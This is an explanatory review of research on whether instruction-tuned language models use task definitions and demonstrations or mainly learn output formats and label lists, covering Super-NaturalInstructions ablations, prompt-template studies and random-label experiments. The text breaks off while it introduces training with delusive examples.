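# Do instruction-tuned language models learn tasks or shortcuts?

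## Instruction tuning and the question of shortcuts

Instruction tuning further trains a language model on many tasks, each stated in words and shown with the answers its developers want. It follows pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but responds erratically to requests. Given a question, it may produce an answer or three more questions. Instruction tuning makes the model respond to requests more reliably, including on tasks that never appeared in the tuning data.

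In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task, and tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on every cluster except the one they meant to test. With no worked examples in the prompt, the tuned model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. They defined unseen tasks strictly. To test textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they removed both the entailment and the paraphrase datasets from training, because the two kinds of task are so similar.

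Memorised answers are a poor explanation for a gain of that kind. A more natural explanation is that the model learned to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues found some support for this, since models tuned on the same data without the instructions did substantially worse on unseen tasks. But an instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative?" both describes a judgement and lists the two words that count as an answer, so deleting all of it doesn't show which part helped. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, corrupted parts of the instructions separately and found that this often reduced performance only slightly, so tuned models may be learning something much simpler than the task.

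### Super-NaturalInstructions

Kung and Peng worked with a public collection of tasks, which outsiders can alter and retrain on as they cannot with the unreleased data behind commercial models. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, built it with 88 contributors. It holds 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, and every task has the same parts:

- a definition, 56.6 words long on average, which should state completely how an input turns into an output;
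- positive examples, about three per task, each a correct input-output pair with a short explanation;
- negative examples, between two and three per task, each with an incorrect or invalid output and an explanation of the fault;
- instances, the input-output pairs for training or testing, about 3,100 per task on average and never more than 6,500.

Wang and colleagues set aside twelve whole task categories for testing, including textual entailment, word analogy and title generation. These contain 154 tasks, 119 of them in English. They dropped any remaining English task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 for training (Kung and Peng count 756). Each test task contributes at most 100 instances.

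The goal has a compact statement. Let I_t be the instruction for task t, made up of its definition and some demonstrations, and let (x, y) be an instance of that task. The model M should satisfy

M(I_t, x) = y

for a task t none of whose instances were in the training data. Since M has had no practice on t, whatever it does about this particular task must come from I_t, or from what pretraining had already left in the model.

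On the English test tasks, Wang and colleagues found that copying the output of a randomly chosen demonstration, with no language model involved, scored 28.5 out of 100. An untuned 11-billion-parameter T5 model did barely better, at 30.2. Its tuned counterpart, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0, more than double the score from copying, and a model trained directly on the test tasks scored 74.3.

Wang and colleagues concluded that models do learn to follow instructions. The Allen Institute for AI's *Introduction* to the benchmark states the project's expectation that a model with an "understanding" of instructions should solve any unseen task that comes with them. Even if that is true, the converse inference, from success on unseen tasks to understanding, holds only if no simpler pattern would have produced the same success.

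### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data of the same kind as the training data but fails on systematically different data, where the intended rule would still work. Its toy example is a network trained to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by position. Classifying by shape would have fitted the training pictures equally well, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules give the same answers on pictures with the original layout, so testing on more of those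 pictures could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

Language datasets can also contain shortcuts. In an entailment dataset, each item has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must say whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it could not have been judging entailment, yet it got 67.0% right on SNLI, a standard entailment dataset, where always choosing the most common label gets 34.3%. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses by taking a premise and inventing one hypothesis for each label, and a quick way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for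 any of her sticks." As a result, words such as "nobody" and "never" signaled the contradiction label even without the premise.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and hard items, which it had got wrong. The best of three full entailment models scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that the models relied heavily on the cues, and the gap supports this. But a model using exactly the classifier's rule would score zero on the hard items, so the full models must also have used something else, perhaps the premise or subtler cues in the hypothesis. A model can use both a shortcut and at least part of the intended rule, and its overall score doesn't show how much it relies on each.

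Entailment data also contains shortcuts when language models write it instead of crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis reach high accuracy on such data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the leading cues for contradiction.

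SNLI is one of the sources of the test tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions. The 757 training tasks include none from the entailment category, so a model tuned on them can hardly learn SNLI's own quirks. But it can still learn any pattern that the training and test tasks share. For example, many task definitions name the permitted answers, and answers tend to be short. A model that learned only this shared form could still do better on all the test tasks, even though their content is new.

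### What there is to learn, and how to score it

The input-output mapping of a task, which concerns content, is the rule that determines which output is correct for each input. The output space, which concerns form, is the set of answers the task permits. Some negative examples in Super-NaturalInstructions violate the mapping, and others fall outside the output space. In a task that asks whether a second sentence gives the cause or the effect of the first, one negative example pairs "My body cast a shadow over the grass. The sun was rising." with the answer "effect", which is permitted but wrong. In a task whose answers must be "A" or "B", another negative example has the output "(A)", which fails because of its brackets, whichever option is right.

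Learning the output space is a shortcut when it replaces learning how inputs map to outputs, but it is not a flaw in itself. A model that judges every review correctly but replies in a paragraph is inconvenient for anyone who needs a label, and Wei and colleagues deliberately appended the list of options to their classification prompts.

Two metrics recur in this research. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer. If the reference is "negative", then "negative" counts and "The review is negative" does not. For tasks with longer answers, researchers mostly use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, even if other words come between them. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. The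 score is the harmonic mean of the two, on a scale of 0 to 100. For example, if the reference is "detailed observation of stars" and the answer is "observation of distant stars", the shared sequence is "observation of stars". That is three of the four words in each, so the ROUGE-L score is 75, while the exact match score is 0.

ROUGE-L is lenient enough that it can reward shortcuts. For example, if a question asks what sharks have to catch their prey and the reference answer is "sharp jaws", a model that answers "sharp claws" scores 50 even though its answer is false. Wang and colleagues note that copying the input can score high in tasks such as grammar correction. They still use ROUGE-L for their overall results, including the scores of 30.2 and 62.0, because it tracks human ratings closely across models and, for classification tasks, correlates strongly with accuracy (0.970).

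### One task, three places for a wrong label

Ecosyste.ms' *A Repository of Language Instructions for NLP Tasks*, a copy of the project's own documentation, introduces the format with a sentiment task. An invented two-label version, in the layout that Wang and colleagues use by default (a definition and two correct demonstrations), looks like this:

```
Definition: You will see a restaurant review. Decide whether
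the reviewer was satisfied. Answer "positive" or "negative".

Example 1
input: The soup was cold and the waiter forgot us.
output: negative

Example 2
input: Best dumplings I have had in years.
output: positive

Now complete the following example
input: We are coming back next week with friends.
output:
```

All of that is the prompt. The training target is the single word "positive".

Training raises the probability of the target given the prompt. The loss on one instance is −log p(y | I_t, x), where y is the target, and the labels in the demonstrations enter only as part of I_t. For a task with output space S, the loss splits exactly in two:

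−log p(y | I_t, x) = −log p(S | I_t, x) − log p(y | S, I_t, x)

The first term shrinks as the model learns to answer with any member of S, while the second shrinks only as it learns which member goes with this input. Suppose a base model gives the two labels a total probability of 0.1, split evenly. Using natural logarithms, its loss is about 3.0, of which 2.3 comes from the first term and 0.7 from the second. Learning only the output space removes the 2.3, so most of the possible reduction in loss on this instance doesn't require telling a happy customer from an angry one.

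The effect of a wrong label in the example depends on where the label goes and on which of two idealised models receives it. One model works out the mapping, while the other learns the output space and guesses within it.

Suppose the cold soup review in a training demonstration is mislabeled "positive", but the training target stays correct. The model can still learn the mapping from the definition and the targets, because it receives a correct answer for every review it trains on. But it gets less practice using demonstrations, so it should do worse later on tasks with vague definitions, where it has to rely on the examples. A model that only guesses among the permitted answers should be unaffected, because "positive" is still one of them. If models trained this way do about as well as others, the result is consistent with guessing, but also with having learned the mapping from elsewhere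 in the data.

**A demonstration at test time.** Suppose the model saw no sentiment task during tuning, and we make the same change to a test prompt. Its weights are now fixed, so the false label can mislead it only on that prompt. A model that infers the mapping from demonstrations should lose accuracy, and might fall below 50% if both labels are reversed. The guesser stays at 50%. A drop is therefore good evidence that the model uses the pairing of inputs with outputs. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because a model that relies on the definition would also hold steady, though at a higher accuracy, such as 90%, which distinguishes it from the guesser.

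A training example can have a sound prompt but a wrong target, such as "negative" for the customer who is coming back with friends. The loss then rewards the mistake. If every target is reversed, a model that learns the mapping learns it backwards and scores near zero on new reviews of the same kind, while a model that only guesses between the two labels stays at 50%. If the targets are random, there is no mapping to learn, so the second term of the loss cannot average less than ln 2, about 0.7. Tuning can then teach only the output space, though a preference for the right label may survive from pretraining. Predictions for unseen tasks are less certain, because a model might reverse labels only on its training tasks or on new tasks too.

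"Training on wrong labels" can refer to wrong labels in the demonstrations or in the target the model is trained to produce, but only a wrong target pushes the model toward a wrong answer.

The distinction matters in practice because benchmark scores can hide it. A base model that replies in full sentences scores zero on exact match even when its judgement is right. If it is then tuned to answer "positive" to everything, it scores 50 on a balanced two-label task, a large gain that doesn't depend on the input at all. Higher scores can also mislead. Suppose one model applies the task definition, while another chooses from the listed labels using an association from pretraining between praise and the word "positive". Both might score 90 on ordinary reviews. Then a restaurant owner writes a new definition, under which the answer is "positive" if the customer is likely to return, whatever they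 thought of the food. One review says the soup was awful but the customer will be back on Thursday because the restaurant is next door to the office. The first model answers "positive" and the second "negative". Both answers are in the right format, so the owner gets no warning that the second model did not apply the new definition.

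## Training with task definitions cut down to a list of answers

One way to find out whether a model uses a description of its task is to swap the description for something else and see whether the score falls. Webson and Pavlick (2022), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, did this with textual entailment. They wrote more than 30 templates, which are fixed pieces of wording with slots for the premise and the hypothesis. The templates fell into four broad categories:

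- instructive templates, which describe the task ("Are we justified in saying that...");
- misleading templates, which ask for something else, such as whether the hypothesis paraphrases the premise or whether the text is sports news;
- irrelevant templates, which put an unrelated remark between the two sentences, such as a warning that boiling bonito flakes for more than a few seconds spoils the stock;
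- null templates, which contain the two sentences and nothing else.

They then trained several models on between 4 and 256 labelled entailment pairs, using one template at a time. The models learned just as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones, but generally did far worse with null templates. GPT-3 also did no better with instructive templates than with irrelevant ones, although it was given 16 labelled pairs in its prompt instead of being trained on them. The effect of misleading templates varied by model. T0, which had already been instruction-tuned on other tasks, did about as well when the template asked about paraphrase as when it asked about entailment, but worse when it asked about sports news or sentiment. ALBERT, a much smaller model without instruction tuning, showed the opposite pattern.

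All these models had correct answers for the task on which Webson and Pavlick tested them, so they could learn it from the answers whatever the template. The results without labelled pairs are more informative. T0++, a version of T0 tuned on more datasets, scored 78% both with a proper entailment question and with a question about whether the text was grammatical. Every sentence in the dataset was grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have given every item the same answer and scored 52.7%. But T0++ was also the only model that did significantly better with instructive templates than with every other category, so the description did affect its performance.

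The answer words mattered more than the template. With the best instructive template and 32 training pairs, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant entailment and "no" meant no entailment than when Webson and Pavlick swapped the two words. T0 learned much faster when the template asked whether the paragraph started with "the" and the answers were "yes" and "no" than when it asked a proper entailment question and the answers were "cat" and "dog".

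Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant prompts. They found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72%, as one model had, when the only text between premise and hypothesis was a remark about how annoying inflections are. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested this on crowd workers, using easier sentence pairs. With that remark in the prompt, people scored 79%, T0++ 83% and GPT-4 75%. Apparently people given two sentences and a yes-or-no choice tend to guess that they should compare the sentences. Doing well despite an irrelevant prompt therefore doesn't distinguish a model from a person.

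Misleading prompts are better evidence. Webson and colleagues tested them on sentence pairs for which the instructed task and entailment had opposite answers. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and so scored 0% on entailment. T0++ scored 100% on entailment, so it never did what the prompt asked. Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%. GPT-4 also scored 100% on this prompt, but over all the misleading prompts it came closer to the human pattern than the other models.

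### Label lists in place of definitions

Kung and Peng tested whether instruction tuning on hundreds of tasks needs the task descriptions to improve a model's performance on unseen tasks. They tuned T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters, on Super-NaturalInstructions with original task definitions, simplified definitions or none. Each model received the same kind of definition in testing as in training, so a model tuned on simplified definitions never received a full one, even for an unseen task. They repeated the comparison with 10, 20, 50, 200 and 800 examples per task. All training targets were correct, and every prompt included two correct demonstrations.

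To write the simplified definitions, Kung and Peng manually checked how the original definition of every task described the output space. In one task, the model gets a short story with a beginning, two possible middles and an ending, and must answer "1" or "2" to pick the middle that makes the story incoherent. The simplified definition is "Label: 1. Label: 2.", which doesn't mention a story or that the right answer is the implausible middle.

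Other tasks have answers built from a fixed vocabulary. For example, a navigation task requires sequences of commands such as "I_WALK" and "I_JUMP", and its simplified definition lists the commands without explaining how to combine them. If the original definition named no labels, as in all the generative tasks and a few classification tasks, the simplified definition was empty. The "simplified" and "empty" conditions are therefore the same for generative tasks, and the model receives only the demonstrations and the input.

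Models tuned on simplified definitions scored almost the same as models tuned on the originals, both in exact match on classification tasks and in ROUGE-L on generative tasks. Kung and Peng's best model reached 52.8 ROUGE-L, against 48 for Wang and colleagues' model of the same size, so a badly trained baseline doesn't explain the result. Kung and Peng accept the earlier finding that removing definitions lowers scores, but attribute the loss to the missing output space. They conclude that models may use only this part of the definition during instruction tuning, and support this with a comparison to random guessing among the permitted answers.

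The result also held for other models. Kung and Peng trained a 3-billion-parameter T0 on T0's own data, keeping only the labels in classification prompts and deleting generative prompts entirely. It scored 60.69 overall, against 61.93 with the original prompts. They then tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on Super-NaturalInstructions, this time with one demonstration per prompt:

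| Model and definitions | Classification (exact match) | Generation (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, not tuned, original definitions | 4.40 | 14.31 |
| LLaMA, tuned and tested with original definitions | 59.19 | 48.80 |
| LLaMA, tuned and tested with simplified definitions | 56.61 | 45.75 |
| Alpaca, no further tuning, original definitions | 45.08 | 44.40 |
| Alpaca, no further tuning, simplified definitions | 41.66 | 34.80 |

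Tuning on simplified definitions gave LLaMA about 95% of the gain on classification tasks and 91% on generative ones. The loss of about three points is small but probably not noise, because Kung and Peng found nearly the same loss when they tuned Alpaca on the two kinds of definition (3.16 and 3.00 points).

Alpaca is a LLaMA model that its developers had already tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. Kung and Peng tested it without tuning it on their own data. Replacing the original definitions with simplified ones lowered its score by 3.42 points on classification and 9.60 on generation, so Alpaca must have been using the descriptions of generative tasks. Because Kung and Peng replaced the definitions only at test time, this result shows that a model tuned with instructions relies on them. It is consistent with the retraining experiments, which show that a model tuned without descriptions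 can score nearly as well by other means.

Newer instruction-tuned models also depend on instructions at test time. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) removed the instructions from multiple-choice knowledge questions, and scores fell significantly in five of six conditions, which differed in how the prompt labelled the options. Without instructions, scores also varied more between equivalent label styles. This is evidence that the models use the instructions, but it doesn't show whether they use the part that describes the task, the part that specifies the answer format, or both.

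### What the demonstrations can replace

The two demonstrations that Kung and Peng left in the prompt may explain much of their result. Wang and colleagues had trained 3-billion-parameter models on different combinations of the parts of an instruction and tested each model on the combination it was trained with. The model given only a short string naming the dataset and task category scored 21.2 ROUGE-L on unseen tasks, and the one given only the definition scored 45.0. The model given two demonstrations and no definition scored 49.3, and the one given both scored 54.3. The definition therefore raised the score by about 24 points when it replaced the name, but by only 5 points when it was added to two demonstrations.

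Kung and Peng therefore measured the value of definitions in a setting where definitions could add little. Two worked examples of the story task would show that the answers are "1" and "2" and that each input is a story with two candidate middles. A capable model might work out from them how to pick the right middle. We should expect near-equal scores whether models learn only the output space or infer the task from the demonstrations. Kung and Peng also falsified the demonstrations, but in a separate experiment that kept the original definitions in the prompt.

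An earlier result from Wei and colleagues is compatible with all this. Their 137-billion-parameter model did much worse on unseen tasks when they tuned it without instructions, and their prompts had no demonstrations from which it could have inferred the task. In one version, the training prompt for a translation task was just the English sentence. They had to add instructions in testing to indicate which task to perform, so the model was tested on a kind of prompt it had never trained on. In another version, the training prompts began with the names of the task and dataset. This also did much worse, even when the test prompts used such names too, so the mismatch between training and test prompts can't be the whole explanation. But neither version replaced the instruction with a list of permitted answers, which is the comparison needed to support Kung and Peng's argument.

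### A task on which the two metrics disagree

The one gap Kung and Peng found between original and simplified definitions was on classification tasks, where the original definitions gave slightly higher ROUGE-L scores but almost the same exact match. They traced the difference to tasks such as one in which the model must decide what a marked number in a text refers to. Six of the labels are single words, such as "YEAR", "AGE" and "CURRENCY". The seventh, "REFERENCE", applies when the text mentions what the number refers to, and the model must add the relevant words, as in "REFERENCE phone number". This label accounts for 94% of the correct answers in the test data.

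Neither model got any of these answers exactly right. But the model trained with original definitions predicted "REFERENCE" 55% of the time, compared with only 4% for the model trained with simplified definitions. If the correct answer is "REFERENCE phone number", the single word "REFERENCE" scores 50 on ROUGE-L and 0 on exact match. As a result, the model trained with original definitions scored 33.8 points higher in ROUGE-L on this task.

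Kung and Peng suggest that the model favoured "REFERENCE" because the word appears eight times in the original definition, while the other labels each appear less than twice. Choosing a label because it is repeated would be a shortcut. However, the original definition also contains a rule that "REFERENCE" takes priority whenever another label would fit too. A model that applied this rule would also predict "REFERENCE" often, and the rule is missing from the simplified definition. Kung and Peng's data can't distinguish these explanations, but an experiment using a definition that kept the rule and repeated "AGE" eight times could.

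### Removing one kind of content at a time

In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) divided the same definitions into finer parts. Three of them sorted the text of every definition into eight types of content: the main description of the input, further details about the input, the action to perform, mentions of the input within the action, the main description of the output, further details about the output, the list of labels, and the meanings of the labels. The three agreed closely on a shared sample of 150 definitions (a Fleiss kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team then removed selected types of content from all the definitions, retrained the model, and tested it on 76 tasks held out from the usual training set, with the same content missing from their definitions. They kept two demonstrations in the prompt, as Kung and Peng did, and averaged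 the results over three training runs.

They also tried more drastic changes. One was to shuffle all the words of the definition. Another was to replace the definition with a short form of metadata, which gave the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and, for classification tasks, its list of labels. The ROUGE-L scores for two sizes of T5 were:

| Definition in training and testing | 770M, all tasks | 3B, all tasks | 3B, classification | 3B, generation |
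|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 47.55 | 53.63 | 70.82 | 41.17 |
| None | 43.56 | 44.26 | 55.64 | 35.99 |
| Full, words shuffled | 45.25 | 48.57 | 64.10 | 37.26 |
| Metadata and label list | 46.79 | 53.21 | 73.43 | 39.24 |
| No input descriptions | 50.01 | 51.61 | 64.94 | 41.92 |
| No label list | 44.95 | 46.34 | 60.45 | 36.09 |
| No label meanings | 46.86 | 47.25 | 61.28 | 37.04 |
| No label list or meanings | 43.58 | 43.85 | 55.30 | 35.53 |

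Much of this supports Kung and Peng. Removing all information about labels left 80% of the text, but the 3-billion-parameter model then scored 43.85, no better than the 44.26 it scored with no definition at all. Removing descriptions of the input lowered the larger model's score by about two points and raised the smaller model's score.

But label information includes more than the output space, which is the list of permitted answers, such as "Yes, No". It also includes label meanings, which explain when each answer is correct and so are part of the input-output mapping. For example, one task in the collection requires "Yes" if a given verb is a negation, and another requires "Yes" if one event plausibly expresses a desire for another. Both tasks have the same output space, so a model that learned only the output space could not tell them apart.

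Yin and colleagues found that label meanings mattered more in the larger model. Without them, classification scores fell by 2.8 points at 770 million parameters and by 9.5 points at 3 billion. Kung and Peng's main experiments used the 770-million-parameter model, where the effect was smaller. Model size can't fully explain the difference between the two studies' results, though, because Kung and Peng's LLaMA model was larger still and lost only 2.58 points on classification. The two groups used different base models, test tasks and metrics, so it is hard to infer a clear trend with model size from these numbers.

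The effect also depends on whether the model has met the labels before. Yin and colleagues divided the classification tasks into those whose set of labels also occurred in training and those whose set of labels was new, and measured the change in score when they removed each kind of label information:

| Removed from the definition | Labels seen in training | Labels not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
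| Label list | +0.12 | −15.85 |
| Label meanings | −13.21 | −6.09 |

Listing the labels doesn't help when they are familiar, because the model has already answered "Yes" or "No" on many training tasks. But what "Yes" stands for varies from task to task, and without that information the model scored 13.21 points lower. When the labels are new, the list helps more than the explanations of what they mean. This may be because unusual labels are more descriptive than "Yes" and "No", so their names already convey some of the meaning.

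The loss of 13.21 points is hard to reconcile with the view that tuned models use a definition only to learn the output space. The models already knew the output space of these tasks, and removing the label list made no difference, so the loss came from removing the definitions' other content.

The metadata result seems to point the other way. It is good evidence that a model doesn't need full sentences, but weaker evidence that it doesn't need to be told what the task is. With metadata, which contain no label meanings, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 73.43 on classification tasks, slightly more than with full definitions. This should not have happened if label meanings were indispensable. But the metadata include a category name, which can convey in two words much of what the definition takes a paragraph to explain. The held-out tasks included one in the category "Spam Classification",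 and anyone who sees this category and a pair of labels can guess the rest. Kung and Peng's simplified definitions have no such hint, and none of Yin and colleagues' conditions gives the model only the label list.

Removing label meanings from a full definition lowers the score by 9.5 points, yet two or three words of metadata can make up for them. This is still odd, because the rest of the definition usually describes the task too. Yin and colleagues suspect that the definitions, which many different people wrote, are too inconsistent for models to find the important parts reliably. To test this, they rewrote each definition as a fixed form with three fields: input, action and output. On the 119 standard test tasks, this raised the score of the 770-million-parameter model from 47.50 to 50.84 and that of the 3-billion-parameter model from 54.08 to 55.58. The forms contained less text than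 the originals and no new information, so the models had evidently not been using everything in the original definitions. The larger model gained less, which suggests that it was already better at using them. However, part of the gain could come just from the fixed form making the label list easier to find.

In Yin and colleagues' experiments, removing the label information also lowered the larger model's score on generative tasks, from 41.17 to 35.53, about as low as with no definition. Generative tasks have no labels, so their definitions had lost nothing relevant. The researchers say they cannot easily explain the drop. Perhaps a model trained on classification definitions without their most useful part learns to make little use of definitions in general. If so, some of the loss on classification tasks could have the same cause, and the scores after retraining would overstate the value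 of the missing content.

Yin and colleagues also shortened definitions without retraining. Starting from a model tuned on full definitions, they tried deleting one phrase at a time from the definition of each held-out task and kept every deletion that didn't lower the score on 100 examples. They then measured the effect on 100 other examples of the same task. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the procedure kept only 41% of the words, and the average score rose from 50.3 to 53.1. The shortened definitions are mostly unnatural fragments, often without the main verb, but the procedure kept 80% of the label meanings, compared with 33% of the main input descriptions. These models ignore much of a definition, but they use more of it than the list of permitted answers.

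### Tuning on scrambled instructions

Kung and Peng tuned models with up to 7 billion parameters, and Yin and colleagues tuned models with up to 3 billion. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) also tuned larger ones in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*. They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion on about 123,000 instructions, nearly half from Super-NaturalInstructions. They varied the share of damaged instructions from none to all. They damaged instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words, and left the training targets intact.

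Models tuned entirely on damaged instructions did about as well on undamaged tests as models tuned on clean ones, and sometimes slightly better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, Llama-70B scored 78.6% after tuning on damaged instructions and 78.1% after tuning on clean ones. Alajrami and colleagues conclude that fully understanding the instructions may not always be necessary for learning tasks.

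This is weaker evidence than it looks. In most cases the damage affected only about a quarter of the words in an instruction. The paper's example turns "Summarize the following paragraph" into "following the Summarize paragraph", which is clumsy but still identifies the task, so a model that depended entirely on the meaning of its instructions could learn from it. On many of the tests, tuning also brought hardly any benefit, so there was little for damaged instructions to reduce. Qwen-7B scored 74.3% on MMLU before instruction tuning and the same after tuning on either intact or damaged instructions. Three of the four models gained no more than 0.2 points on MMLU from either kind.

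A few of their results avoid one or both of these problems. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Qwen-72B scored 26.4% before tuning when it had to answer directly, without writing out its reasoning. Tuning on clean instructions raised this to 66.6%, and tuning on damaged ones raised it to 67.1%. The gain was large, and damaging the instructions did not reduce it. Much of the gain may come from a change in how the model answers, since the untuned model scored 82.7% on the same tasks when it could reason step by step first.

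Alajrami and colleagues also tuned Llama-8B on instructions whose words had all been shuffled. They then measured how often it gave answers that were both true and informative to questions that invite common misconceptions. The untuned model did so 33.5% of the time, the model tuned on clean instructions 60.2% and the model tuned on shuffled ones 61.3%. Shuffling the words therefore did not reduce the gain from tuning. But a shuffled instruction still contains every word of the original, and words can be informative even out of order. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, shuffled definitions kept nearly half of the benefit that the 3-billion-parameter model got from intact ones. Kung and Peng's label lists remove the words as well, but nobody has yet reported testing such lists on models as large as those of Alajrami and colleagues.

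## Training with wrong demonstrations in the prompt

When Kung and Peng cut definitions down to lists of answers, they left two correct demonstrations in every prompt. A demonstration carries several kinds of information. For example, a review about cold soup followed by the word "negative" shows what inputs look like, one permitted answer and where the answer goes. It also shows that this review counts as negative, and only that part belongs to the input-output mapping. Researchers can test whether a model uses the mapping by changing the answer and leaving the rest alone.

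### Random labels in the prompts of untuned models

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of wrong demonstrations on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from demonstrations in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. They used six language models, mainly without instruction tuning, with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters. The 26 datasets comprised 16 classification tasks and ten multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations and, by default, no description of the task. The researchers compared prompts with correct labels, prompts with labels drawn at random from the permitted ones, and prompts with no demonstrations.

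The experiments used two prediction methods. The direct method chooses the label with the highest probability given the input, and the channel method chooses the label that gives the input the highest probability. With either method, random labels generally lowered scores by 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the demonstrations' inputs with random sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups Min and colleagues tried. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the direct method. They concluded that demonstrations mainly indicate what kind of text and what answers to expect. On this view, the model already learned how inputs map to labels during pretraining, for example by linking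 glowing reviews with the word "positive".

MetaICL, one of the six models, is especially relevant to instruction tuning. It is GPT-2 Large trained further on many tasks, always with correct demonstrations in the prompt. Random labels lowered its performance by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Min and colleagues suspect that this kind of training teaches a model to use the easy parts of a demonstration, such as its format, and to ignore the mapping from inputs to labels. They also expected their findings to hold for models that follow instructions. If so, wrong demonstrations should barely harm an instruction-tuned model's performance.

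### Larger effects in later experiments

On a two-label task, random labelling leaves about half the demonstrations correct. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly ten points on classification, though it still did better than with no demonstrations. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave the same model 40 demonstrations on each of 14 classification datasets. Its score fell by 15 points with random labels and by 28 with labels that were all wrong in a consistent way. On tasks with more than two labels, a wrong answer need not be the one the false demonstrations imply. The model chose the implied label about twice as often with 40 false demonstrations as with none, so it was picking up the false mapping and not just making more errors.

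Averages over many datasets can also hide large effects. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), another team took 17 classification datasets, varied the percentage s of demonstrations with correct labels, and fitted a straight line to the accuracy:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁s

The slope β₁ was about 0.31, so accuracy would fall by about 31 points if the labels went from all correct to all wrong. For individual datasets, the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. It was steepest on a hate speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels.

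Part of that gap arises because the hate speech data are unbalanced, so reversing the labels also changes how often each one appears in the prompt. But when the team balanced the demonstrations on datasets of this kind, the average slope for GPT-J was still 0.308. The flattest slopes came from tasks on which the models barely beat chance even with correct demonstrations. Wrong labels can't lower accuracy much on those tasks, so averages that include them make models look more robust than they are.

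The effect of random labels also depends on model size. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, a model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and labels and applies what it learned in pretraining, so it doesn't matter which label is paired with which input. In task learning, it infers a new mapping from the pairs. Across 16 classification datasets, accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat with larger models and more demonstrations, while accuracy with correct labels rose. The gap was small in small models, as Min and colleagues had found, but large models did use the pairing. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is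 associated with worse in-context learning.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect every drop in the probability of the correct label. If that probability falls from 0.95 to 0.6, the model still gives the right answer. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured the log likelihood of the correct label. Random labels lowered it on all nine tasks for their largest model, LLaMA-2-70B. They also built a task that pretraining could not have covered, in which the models had to identify which of two researchers on the team had written a private message. The models learned from the demonstrations to do this significantly better than chance.

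Some models in these later experiments were instruction-tuned. On a news classification task, random labels lowered the log likelihood by 0.90 for Falcon-40B and by 0.77 for its instruction-tuned version. On a sentiment task, the drops were 0.34 and 0.25. Tuning may have weakened the dependence on the pairing of inputs and labels, but most of it remained. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested a newer tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on eight classification tasks. Eight correct demonstrations raised its average accuracy from 69.5% to 79.3%, while flipped labels lowered it.

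The part of Min and colleagues' result that holds up is narrower than their title suggests. Small models given a moderate number of demonstrations of a familiar classification task lose little performance when the labels are random. But in all these experiments, the wrong labels appeared only at test time.

### Delusive examples during instruction tuning

Kung and Peng put wrong demonstrations into the training prompts. They used the same 770-million-parameter T5 model and collection of tasks as in their experiments on definitions, but now every prompt contained the full original definition. They made three versions of the training data, in which each prompt had one correct demonstration, one "delusive example", or no demonstration. A delusive example has the right kind of input and output, but the output is wrong for that input. They took the delusive examples from the negative examples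 that come with each task, and used only one per prompt because the collection has too few of them.

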